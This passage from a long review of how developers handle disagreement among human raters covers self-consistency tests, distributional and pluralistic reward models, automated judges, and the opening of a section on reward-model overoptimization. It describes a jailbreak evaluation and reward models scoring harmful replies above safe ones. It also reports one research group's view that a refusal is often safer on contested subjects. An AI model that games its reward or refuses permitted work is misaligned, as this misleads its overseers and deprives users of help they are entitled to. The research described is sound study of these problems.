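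Hiring more raters doesn't separate error from real difference. With a thousand raters per comparison, about 840 pick one reply and 160 pick the other whether the split comes from error or from taste. Whether a developer calls the 160 mistaken or a minority depends on which cause the developer assumes. Gruber and colleagues point out that the usual way of deciding is circular, because researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use the task's subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

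### Asking the same rater again

Having the same rater label an item twice separates error from real difference. Raters with fixed tastes repeat their labels every time, while raters who err independently each time repeat theirs only 73% of the time, because their second label matches their first no more often than another rater's would.

If self-consistency falls between 73% and 100%, it gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement is stable. Suppose each rater has a settled preference between two replies but sometimes clicks the wrong one, and everyone slips at the same rate. When two raters' preferences match, their labels match as often as one rater's repeated labels do. When their preferences differ, their labels match only if exactly one of them slips. So

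a = M × s + (1 − M) × (1 − s)

where a is the agreement between raters, s is self-consistency and M is how often two raters' settled preferences match. With a at 73% and s at 85%, M is 83%. Each rater slips about 8% of the time, and removing the slips would cut disagreement from 27% to 17%.

Even a self-consistency of 73% doesn't prove that there is a right answer. If all the raters shared the same weak preference, choosing reply A 84% of the time and reply B otherwise, their labels would look exactly like those of raters who try to report a correct answer and sometimes fail. Developers also have to decide what to do with unstable labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often failed to repeat their slight preferences, so the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out weak preferences that may be real.

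High self-consistency is also ambiguous, because a rater can repeat the same error. A rater who thinks Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president will choose the wrong reply both times, as will one who misread the instructions and judges politeness instead of accuracy, or one who always mistakes length for quality. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) borrows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (a rater repeats their own labels), reproducibility (other raters give the same labels) and accuracy (the labels match a standard). Asking a rater to label the same item again measures only stability.

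When raters judge the same items twice, memory can raise their agreement with themselves if they recall an earlier choice and repeat it to seem consistent. A longer gap between sessions weakens the memory but gives real opinions more time to change. Repeats also make the job longer, and tired raters may relax their standards, which would lower the agreement.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters barely changed their similarity scores when they rated a pair again, but different raters' scores correlated at only 0.445 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.688 for similarity of form. Perhaps each rater had a stable but different idea of what it takes for two replies to mean the same thing. The evidence is limited because each rater repeated only a few pairs, and each rater's consistency was measured as an average change in points, which isn't directly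 comparable to a correlation.

Repeat ratings can also show that a disagreement was not stable. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored texts by how subjective they were, and two of the raters later rescored 250 of the texts. In the first round, no two raters' scores for those 250 texts had a correlation stronger than 0.24, positive or negative. In the second round, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.678, higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores (0.579 and 0.419).

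If the original differences had come from fixed tastes, they should have reappeared. But the raters may have started interpreting the scale the same way between the two rounds. The choice of texts could also explain some of the improvement. The 250 texts included a group whose first scores were more than 50 points apart, and choosing texts with large gaps tends to pick out scores that were unusually far off.

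### When raters give the same word different meanings

If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another supportive and a third actionable, they can agree completely on how informative, supportive and actionable a reply is and still give it different scores for helpfulness. Each may also give the same score a month later, which makes the disagreement look like a stable difference in taste.

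Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, use the term measurement non-invariance when a question measures different things for different people. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks can't detect it. If raters value different things, a developer might personalize the replies, but if they interpret "helpful" differently, the developer should first rewrite the question.

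Detecting non-invariance usually takes several questions about each reply. Researchers can use factor analysis to find answers that rise and fall together. If helpfulness scores follow accuracy scores in one group of raters and warmth scores in another, the groups probably mean different things by "helpful". Researchers can also test for differential item functioning by comparing the groups' answers to one question after accounting for differences on the others. Neither statistical check can be run on a dataset that records only which reply won. Interviewers can also ask raters how they understood the question.

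Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a model that separates a rater's general strictness from an unusual use of one question. It comes from Rasch measurement theory and predicts how likely a rater is to choose an answer over the next milder one:

log-odds = θ − δ − α − τ

For hate speech, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme a comment must be for raters to say yes to the question, α is the rater's personal threshold, and τ is the threshold for that answer. If one rater's log-odds of choosing the stronger of two answers are 2, that rater chooses it 88% of the time, and a second rater whose threshold is 2 points higher chooses it 50% of the time. The second rater just has a higher threshold overall if the same gap appears on every question, but the two probably understand "insult" differently if it appears only on the question about insults.

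Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. Nine language models rated 5,990 of the comments. Rankings based on the language models' answers were similar to those based on people's answers, with a correlation of 0.916. But relative to the milder questions, the language models had a much higher threshold than people did for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, which comparing rankings alone would not have shown.

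Agreement can also hide a faulty scale. The nine models agreed well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.758, but its answer options did not work as an ordered scale. The step up to a stronger answer sometimes required a less hateful comment than the step before it. Human ratings had a similar problem on the genocide question, so the collection's creators merged its five answers into two.

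These methods can identify raters who interpret a question differently from others, but they cannot detect a misreading that all raters share. They also cannot determine which meaning of "helpful" a developer should want.

### A separate truth for each rater

Chew and colleagues extend their measurement model to cases where raters may each have their own correct label. Instead of one true value per item, rater i has a personal truth for item j:

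personal truth = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the interpretation that the population shares, and δ_ij is the rater's stable departure from it (δ has a different meaning in the Rasch model). The label the rater gives on occasion t also depends on the item's difficulty (β_j), the rater's general tendencies (ρ_i) and momentary error (σ_ijt). The examples below come from their illustration of raters deciding whether remarks are offensive.

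| Term | Example | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interpretation, μ_j | Most people find a remark offensive | Many raters per item |
| Individual departure, δ_ij | One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does | The same raters labelling the same items more than once |
| Item difficulty, β_j | Neither rater can settle on a label for "Oh, that's just perfect" | Many raters per item, with repeats |
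| Rater tendency, ρ_i | A rater who considers sarcasm offensive keeps failing to notice it | Many shared items, plus a check against the rater's own standard |
| Momentary error, σ_ijt | A rater mislabels "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" once | Repeats |

If each rater labels an item only once, nobody can separate a rater's stable reaction to that item from momentary error. Each physician in the HealthBench data judged a case only once, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't make this distinction.

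Repeated labels don't separate all the terms, either. A rater who keeps marking sarcastic remarks as inoffensive may have missed the sarcasm, or may have noticed it and not minded. The shared interpretation is also hard to distinguish from the item's difficulty, because a misleading item can lead everyone to the same wrong label. Resolving either problem requires comparing the labels with something else, such as an outside standard or the rater's own later review.

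Chew and colleagues used a dataset with such reviews, covering the same 500 sentence pairs on which they had studied ambiguity. Four raters labelled each pair and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the raters judged whether each label and reason made sense, including their own, without being told whose they were. Chew and colleagues scored the labels against the consensus, and in another analysis they counted a label as an error if the rater later rejected their own reason for it.

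Error rates measured against the consensus varied more between items than between raters, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. When measured against the raters' own later judgments, they varied a great deal between raters (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). Ambiguity made departures from the consensus much more likely, but it lowered the odds of raters rejecting their own reasons by about a third. So raters often stood by their labels on items where others disagreed with them. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth.

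Their own test doesn't support that conclusion so clearly. They modelled whether each rater accepted the labels and reasons that others had given. They argue that if raters had separate truths, acceptance should depend much more on who wrote the label, and on the pairing of writer and judge, than on the item. The variance was 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairings and 0.94 for items. The largest component, 1.16, was for how readily each judge accepted anyone's reasons. These results suggest a mixture of difficult items, strict and lenient judges, and some real differences in interpretation.

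Four raters are also too few to show how people in general differ. The model has a term for momentary error, but the two "trials" used to estimate it were two ways of scoring the same label, not two attempts at labelling. Chew and colleagues caution that two raters may consistently agree because they share a shortcut or expertise, which wouldn't make their interpretation correct.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

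Even a complete record of someone's choices would not, by itself, separate their values from their mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, biases and mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

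Suppose the dissenting PostgreSQL rater picks the speech every time. At least three combinations produce this behaviour:

- The rater values the speech more and picks what they value most.
- The rater values the command prompt more and picks what they value least.
- The rater values neither and picks the speech out of habit.

Observing the rater in more situations won't separate error from real difference, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the rater would do in every situation. Every reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it, even if that planner ignores the reward and follows a fixed list of actions. If an AI system tried to serve the rater without further assumptions, then whatever it did, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible loss under some compatible reward function.

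Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Describing a person as having no values, only fixed habits, takes a program barely longer than one for the behaviour itself. Reversing the person's values in a description, and having them pursue the opposite of what they value, adds only two minus signs and leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

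Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the realistic combination is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. They present this as a conjecture, and it is more open to doubt than the argument about reversed values, which doesn't depend on it. People's values help cause their behaviour, so the shortest description of the behaviour might include those values.

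The Bradley-Terry model has the same ambiguity when it includes β, which measures how reliably people's choices follow what they value. Reversing the sign of β and of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people usually choose what they prefer. The labels can't confirm this assumption, but few people would seriously doubt it.

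Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hope that a small number of them will be enough. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must already share some assumptions beyond simplicity. For many labels, modest assumptions seem to be enough. If a rater who picked the Zuma reply looks up the president and switches, most people would agree that the first label was an error.

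Data are less helpful for separating error from real difference when people disagree about what counts as a bias. Suppose raters tend to choose the longer of two equally informative replies. They may enjoy the extra detail, or they may mistake length for quality. A developer could point out the possible mistake and ask them to choose again, but would have to assume the new answers deserve more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. The answers alone don't show whether these people corrected a mistake or gave up a reasonable view.

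### What other study designs can settle

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can show whether the wording affects raters' scores. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording. Someone still has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing, which was difficult with the reactor prompts. Swapping the left and right replies avoids this problem because the wording stays the same. A rater who then chooses the other reply may just be clicking on the same side each time.

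Recording who the raters are can show whether the same people keep disagreeing in the same way. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for rater characteristics that predicted toxicity labels in three separate splits of the data. Only two predicted them in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Demographic traits and general attitudes predicted the labels less reliably. But both of these predictors are nearly toxicity judgments themselves. They suggest that raters answer related questions consistently, but they don't explain why one person objects to a post and another doesn't.

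Written reasons can reveal that raters were answering different questions. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examined how people explained their judgments of whether one sentence followed from another, and found that they often disagreed because they were judging different parts of the content. In about 13% of cases, people gave the same label but understood the text differently, so reasons can also reveal disagreement that doesn't appear in the labels.

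Raters could select several labels in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), but they chose only one in 83% of responses, so most of the variation was between people who each gave a definite answer. People can still change a definite answer by the following week. Some crowd workers have also defended choices they never made, so the reasons people write down are not always their real ones.

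Developers can also replace one broad judgment with several yes-or-no questions, then use a method proposed by Rair and colleagues to identify which questions divide the raters. By design, the method does not determine whether a divisive question is badly worded or people legitimately differ about it.

Raters who discuss an example before relabelling it can correct errors that would persist if they only labelled it again, because they can share evidence that only one of them had. But they might also change their labels because one of them is confident, or because they want the meeting to end. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), raters who met weekly to debate examples found the meetings helpful, and one described the team as "more or less, on the same page". These impressions are evidence that the raters shared an interpretation, but they don't show that the labels became more accurate.

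A better test would have raters label items privately before and after discussion, in several groups that never meet. If the groups start out divided and all move to the same label after examining the same evidence, the earlier disagreement was probably error, unless the evidence is misleading. If each group settles on a different rule, as Lee's pairs of researchers did, discussion has mostly created local conventions. If some raters keep their original labels after hearing every argument, they are less likely to be simply missing information, but they could still be stubborn.

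Suppose the dissenting PostgreSQL rater sees the replies in the opposite order a month later and picks the speech again. The rater explains that the request sounded like the start of a comedy sketch, and keeps the label after hearing from the other two raters. A misclick or a habit of choosing the reply on one side is now very unlikely. The developer still has to decide whether the assistant should follow the more common interpretation, try to satisfy both, or ask the user.

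The same choice arises with less innocent differences. A fondness for long replies and a prejudice against a dialect can both persist when raters repeat the task, see it reworded or discuss their answers, and both can vary predictably between groups of raters. A developer is probably right to cater to the fondness and correct for the prejudice, but has to justify the different treatment on moral grounds, because the labels don't justify it.

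## Whether modelling disagreement improves reward models and evaluations

Developers can't handle divided requests differently if their reward model gives no sign that raters were divided. To see whether standard reward models do, Zhang and colleagues trained several on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 pairs of replies it had not seen. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores from labels merged across raters. Its predictions for the two replies in a pair differed by these amounts on average:

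| How raters had judged the pair | Average gap between predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Raters diverged | 1.22 |
| Each reply was significantly preferred by someone | 1.34 |
| Most raters saw a tie | 0.86 |

When raters strongly preferred opposite replies, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two replies was still 85% as large as when raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models favour one reply about as decisively in both cases, which slightly overstates the result for this model. Training on every rater's label roughly halved the gaps for ties and for pairs that raters agreed on, but the models still didn't distinguish the pairs that divided raters from the pairs they agreed on.

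Ties caused a similar problem. Skywork's large public reward model gave the reply it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred when raters agreed, and still gave it 76% when most raters had called a tie.

A single score per reply can't show how divided raters are. Two replies can have equal scores because raters find them equally good, or because half strongly prefer the first and half strongly prefer the second.

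### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed, replaces the single score with a range. It works as follows:

1. For each reply, the model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the spread. Another version predicts a histogram, giving a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.
2. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is the chance that a score drawn from A's range is higher than one drawn from B's. For the first version this is Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point.
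3. Training adjusts the means and spreads to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.
4. Developers inspect replies with a wide spread, since something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, probably affected their labels.

A comparison records only a winner, but many comparisons together can show how much an option's value varies. In one simulation, a hidden variable made some options worth a lot half the time and nothing the other half. Such an option wins half its comparisons with ordinary rivals, however good or bad they are, whereas an option that everyone finds mediocre beats the bad rivals and loses to the good ones. The method correctly estimated a wide spread of values for the options that depended on the hidden variable.

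Siththaranjan and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies themselves:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a reply's range)

If the replies' mean scores have a variance of 3 and the scores for a typical reply have a variance of 1, r² is 0.75. The remaining quarter of the variation comes from hidden context.

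They tested the method on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The version that used means and spreads gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The histogram version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, which indicated that something was missing, although neither version received information about which question a rater had answered. But the two versions gave very different values for the same helpfulness labels, so r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much raters disagree.

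The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. For each prompt, the reward model scored one safe reply and one harmful reply. The researchers also tried a cautious rule that ranks replies by the first percentile of their score distribution instead of the mean. Suppose reply A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while reply B has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Ranking by the mean picks B, but the cautious rule picks A, because A's first percentile is 0.53 and B's is −1.03.

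| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Histogram | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Histogram, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

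Predicting a range did not help by itself. Both distributional models favoured harmful replies more often than the standard model did until the researchers applied the cautious rule. The rule works here because a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness, so its predicted scores have a wide spread and a low first percentile.

The same caution could do harm elsewhere. It would steer an assistant away from a "Jabberwocky" recipe that most people love and a few can't stand, and it could let a small group of raters who hate accurate information about vaccines lower the score of any reply that contains it. Whether the worst reactions deserve so much weight is a moral question that can't be settled by measuring how much raters disagree.

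Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use ties and the strength of preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues had ignored. They treat a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match the proportion of raters who gave each label. If two replies have the same mean score and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will significantly prefer one reply, split equally between the two.

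The second model predicts how many raters will give a reply each score from 1 to 5. It flags a reply as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

The researchers compared the models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Standard reward models don't predict division, so for these they treated a small gap between the two scores in a pair as the sign of it.

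| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models | 0.40 to 0.49 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Zhang and colleagues' five-score model | – | 0.648 |

The best model scores 0.16 higher than the standard models. It does better than guessing, but it still ranks a divided pair below an agreed one more than a third of the time. If the 500 test pairs were typical, only about 55 in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2 were strongly divided, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

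A reward model can detect disagreement among raters without getting worse at predicting which reply they prefer. On HelpSteer2, the mean-and-spread model predicted preferences correctly 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a standard Bradley-Terry model. The five-score model was a little less accurate, at 65.9%.

### Too little data or real division

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few relevant labels or because raters are divided. More labels reduce the first kind of uncertainty, but for the second they only give a more precise estimate of how divided raters are.

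Suppose three raters split two to one over the PostgreSQL replies. Someone who started with no idea of how people in general would split could then be 90% confident only that between 25% and 90% of people prefer the command prompt. If 300 raters split 200 to 100, the range narrows to about 62% to 71%. The extra labels remove most of the uncertainty about how people split, but a third of the raters still prefer the speech.

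Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their ranges to represent only disagreement, so the range for a divisive reply would stay wide even with unlimited labels. But real models train on limited data, and their estimates of the spread can be wrong, just as their estimates of the mean can. A model may predict a narrow range for an unusual request because it was trained on requests where everyone agreed.

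One way to detect uncertainty caused by insufficient labels is to train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. Researchers also use this technique against overoptimization. If the models give a reply very different scores, the labels probably didn't provide enough information to determine its score. If they all predict the same wide range of scores, it is more likely that people disagree about the reply.

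The remedy depends on the cause of the uncertainty. A developer who lacks data should collect labels on similar replies. When people disagree, more labels won't show what a particular user wants, but an assistant can ask or offer alternatives. Asking users doesn't resolve uncertainty about facts, though. Their opinions on whether a medical claim is true would be a poor substitute for consulting a doctor.

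If a reply's low first percentile reflects missing data, the cautious rule avoids the unfamiliar reply only until labels arrive, but if it reflects disagreement among raters, the rule will keep avoiding a reply that a minority dislikes, however many labels arrive.

A wide range can also come from raters who judge inconsistently. Asking the user is less useful in that case, because the user may not have a settled preference either.

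### Several reward models in place of one

A range of scores shows that people disagree about a reply, but it doesn't show which replies the same person would like. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of reward models, each with its own consistent ranking. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the share of models that favour one reply equals the share of raters who do. Three equally weighted models would match the PostgreSQL vote if two favoured the command prompt and one favoured the speech.

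The set can be small. Suppose a developer knew every rater's full ranking and picked k raters at random. If a share p of all raters prefer one reply, the share in the sample would have a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters, the typical error would be at most ten percentage points.

No developer has such rankings. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. They instead add models one at a time, training each new model on the errors left by the existing ones and then readjusting how much weight each model gets. The method doesn't require a record of who gave which label, but it requires several labels per comparison.

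On all four datasets tested, three with human labels and one with labels generated by other models, sets of two to four reward models matched how the raters split better than any single model could. The gains faded after about six models.

However, the single model in that comparison was a weak baseline, because Halpern and colleagues restricted it to a yes-or-no prediction for each pair. On a two-to-one split, its squared error is therefore at least (1/3)², or 0.11. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a probability of 2/3 for the same pair and have no error, so the result doesn't show that several models predict splits better than one. The argument for using several models is that each can train its own policy, whereas a single score produces only one policy, whatever probabilities it implies.

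Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the resulting policies. An assistant could show several replies or merge them into one, pick the policy that best fits what the user has asked for, or choose a policy at random in proportion to its weight. They suggest random choice for creative work, where assistants tend to repeat themselves. On highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring public opinion.

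The models may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of raters prefer short replies and half of raters prefer replies with jokes. If the data don't identify the raters, they are equally consistent with the same people liking both and with nobody liking both. Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many populations could produce the same splits, and aim only to find a set of models that matches those splits. A user who picks from such a set might be choosing among combinations of tastes that hardly anyone has.

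Personalized reward models try to predict what one particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 2,830 pairs of replies to real questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each question had a list of what that user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one reply that covered the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human checkers rated the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 on average for meeting the user's wishes, and the second about 1.5. Their ratings for general helpfulness were closer, at about 4.9 and 4.4.

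The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right reply 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. But the general-purpose models received no information about the user, because models not trained to use a user's history did worse with it. Their success must come from qualities that most people like, including whatever made the preferred replies somewhat more helpful. Gemini had also written both replies, which may have made its task easier.

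Reward models designed for personalization did worse, though they were smaller. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained from the same starting point:

| Reward model | Art | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |

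Two of the four methods gained six to ten points on lifestyle and society, and none gained much on art. PAL did no better than guessing. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from several. These results may therefore understate how well the methods work for a regular user.

### Choosing automated judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to evaluate replies. Zhang and colleagues found that these automated judges pick a winner about as often when human raters disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, judges using a widely used prompt picked a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 73.8% of those on which they disagreed, compared with 42.6% of the pairs that raters judged to be tied.

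These verdicts can penalize a reasonable policy. When raters were divided between a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that answered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked for clarification. A chatbot that asked the PostgreSQL user what they meant would probably lose points.

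Zhang and colleagues then used their five-score model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real requests, for prompts likely to divide people. Of the 50 most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge favoured the complying reply every time. In six others, one chatbot asked a clarifying question, and the judge preferred the other reply in five of those cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. That would make the rankings fairer, but developers would still need a separate test of how their systems handle requests that divide people.

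A language model judge that agrees closely with people's ratings may still be a poor choice if the rating form doesn't capture what people think. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater considers more than one rating reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic if it is meant seriously and harmless if it is a joke. If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick one, and people and language models may choose differently.

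Guerdan and colleagues propose instead that raters select every answer that could reasonably apply. They call each selection a response set and calculate, for each answer, the share of response sets that include it. They do the same for the automated judge, asking it about each item ten times, and score it by the squared differences between its shares and the human ones.

In an example based on their figures, 20% of people say a comment can only be toxic, 50% say it can only be non-toxic and 30% accept both answers. The two judges are hypothetical.

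| | Chooses "toxic" when forced | Includes "toxic" in response set | Includes "non-toxic" in response set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, if those who accept both split evenly | 35% | 50% | 80% |
| Judge 1, which never accepts both | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Judge 2, which picks "non-toxic" when it accepts both | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Judge 1 looks perfect and Judge 2 looks too lenient with forced choices, but Judge 2 matches people exactly with response sets. If a website removed any comment that at least 40% of people think could be toxic, Judge 2 would remove this comment, as people would, but Judge 1 would leave it up.

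Guerdan and colleagues found similar reversals with real language models. In the toxicity test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges by forced choices, and Mistral Small seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. In the final version of the study, which covered 11 rating tasks and nine language models, they report that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one their method selects.

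These figures depend on how often human raters would accept a second answer, which the study didn't measure. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated people's response sets. They varied the chance that someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in language models. For judging whether a summary is fluent, that chance ran from 10% to 53% across models. When they set it below about 20% to 30% for people, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of answers rather than the most common one, did nearly as well as response sets.

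The remedy may take fairly little extra work, though. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of label for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. Developers can also add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Response sets take more thought than single answers, and using them doesn't correct the error when a rater accepts an answer because of a mistake.

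### Who benefits, and at what cost

Perspectivist models, which predict each rater's own labels, should be most useful for people whose views differ from the majority's. According to *Beyond Consensus*, some of these models have a separate output for each rater, while others represent each rater by a list of learned numbers, which works better when thousands of people have each given a few labels. A related method, jury learning, predicts how individual people would vote and lets the developer choose the mix of people on the jury. Adding demographic information may improve predictions only slightly.

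*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets and found that they work best for people who agree with others. For each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement with others, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the rating scale's squared range. On a 100-point scale, that adds 250 to the squared error. If predictions for a rater with average disagreement typically missed by 20 points, predictions for a rater one standard deviation above average would miss by about 25.

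The result held when the researchers left out any one family of methods. But some dissenters may be careless rather than have unusual views, and no method can predict random clicks. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to collect valid labels. Having the same people label the same items again would help show how much of the gap comes from stable views that the models could learn.

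Predictions were not significantly more accurate for raters who had given more labels. This is surprising, because more labels should make a person's habits easier to learn. One possible reason is that many methods pull their predictions for each person toward the average, which works poorly for people who aren't typical raters. The study is also correlational, so the result may reflect other differences between people who label a lot and people who label a little.

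Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. That would help where the instructions were unclear. But where people have different values, it would make prediction easier by removing the differences that perspectivists want to keep.

Measuring disagreement also takes many labels. A developer with 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 pairs of replies once or 3,000 pairs four times. If two thirds of people prefer one reply, the share among four random raters will typically differ from that by about 24 percentage points. Halving this error takes 16 raters per pair. Zhang and colleagues argue that using a trained distributional model is cheaper than collecting several labels for every new pair, but training the model still requires pairs with several labels.

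Most of the reported gains are in predicting labels or scoring replies, not in how a finished assistant behaves. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their reward models on existing replies to jailbreaks, without training an assistant on the scores. Zhang and colleagues leave such training to future work. Halpern and colleagues had each of their reward models rank 100 replies to a prompt, as a substitute for training a separate assistant with each. The rankings differed, which suggests the assistants would differ too.

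Predicting disagreement more accurately may not change a trained model's behaviour much. If a developer uses only the mean scores from a distributional reward model, training can still produce a model that almost always gives the majority's preferred answer, even when annotators split two to one.

Ma and colleagues used reward models to select replies and to train policies. Reward models that scored higher on their benchmark tended to produce better results, and this correlation was stronger than for earlier personalization benchmarks. However, they judged the results against the same kind of lists of what each person wanted that they had used to build the benchmark, which probably strengthened the correlation. A more direct test would randomly assign real users to an ordinary assistant or to one that asks what they want or offers alternatives when raters disagree, and compare how often users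 in each group got what they wanted.

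## What overoptimization experiments show when the true objective is in dispute

A developer who predicts disagreement well still has to train an assistant on some score, and too much training on any score can make the assistant worse by the true objective. To detect this, researchers have to measure the true objective separately from the score, which is hard if people disagree about what the objective is. The best-known experiments avoid this difficulty by building in a standard that nobody can dispute.

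### One standard, applied without error

The founding study comes from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how far a developer can safely optimize a reward model. Doing this with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a gold reward model instead. It was the model with 6 billion parameters that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. The experiment had four steps:

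1. A language model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompt.
2. The gold model scored both replies, and the one with the higher score became the preferred reply. This produced 100,000 labels, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. They supplied the proxy reward.
4. The researchers optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked what the gold model made of its replies.

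The experiments used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For both methods, the amount of optimization was measured by d, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. With best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 1,000 replies gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

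The proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

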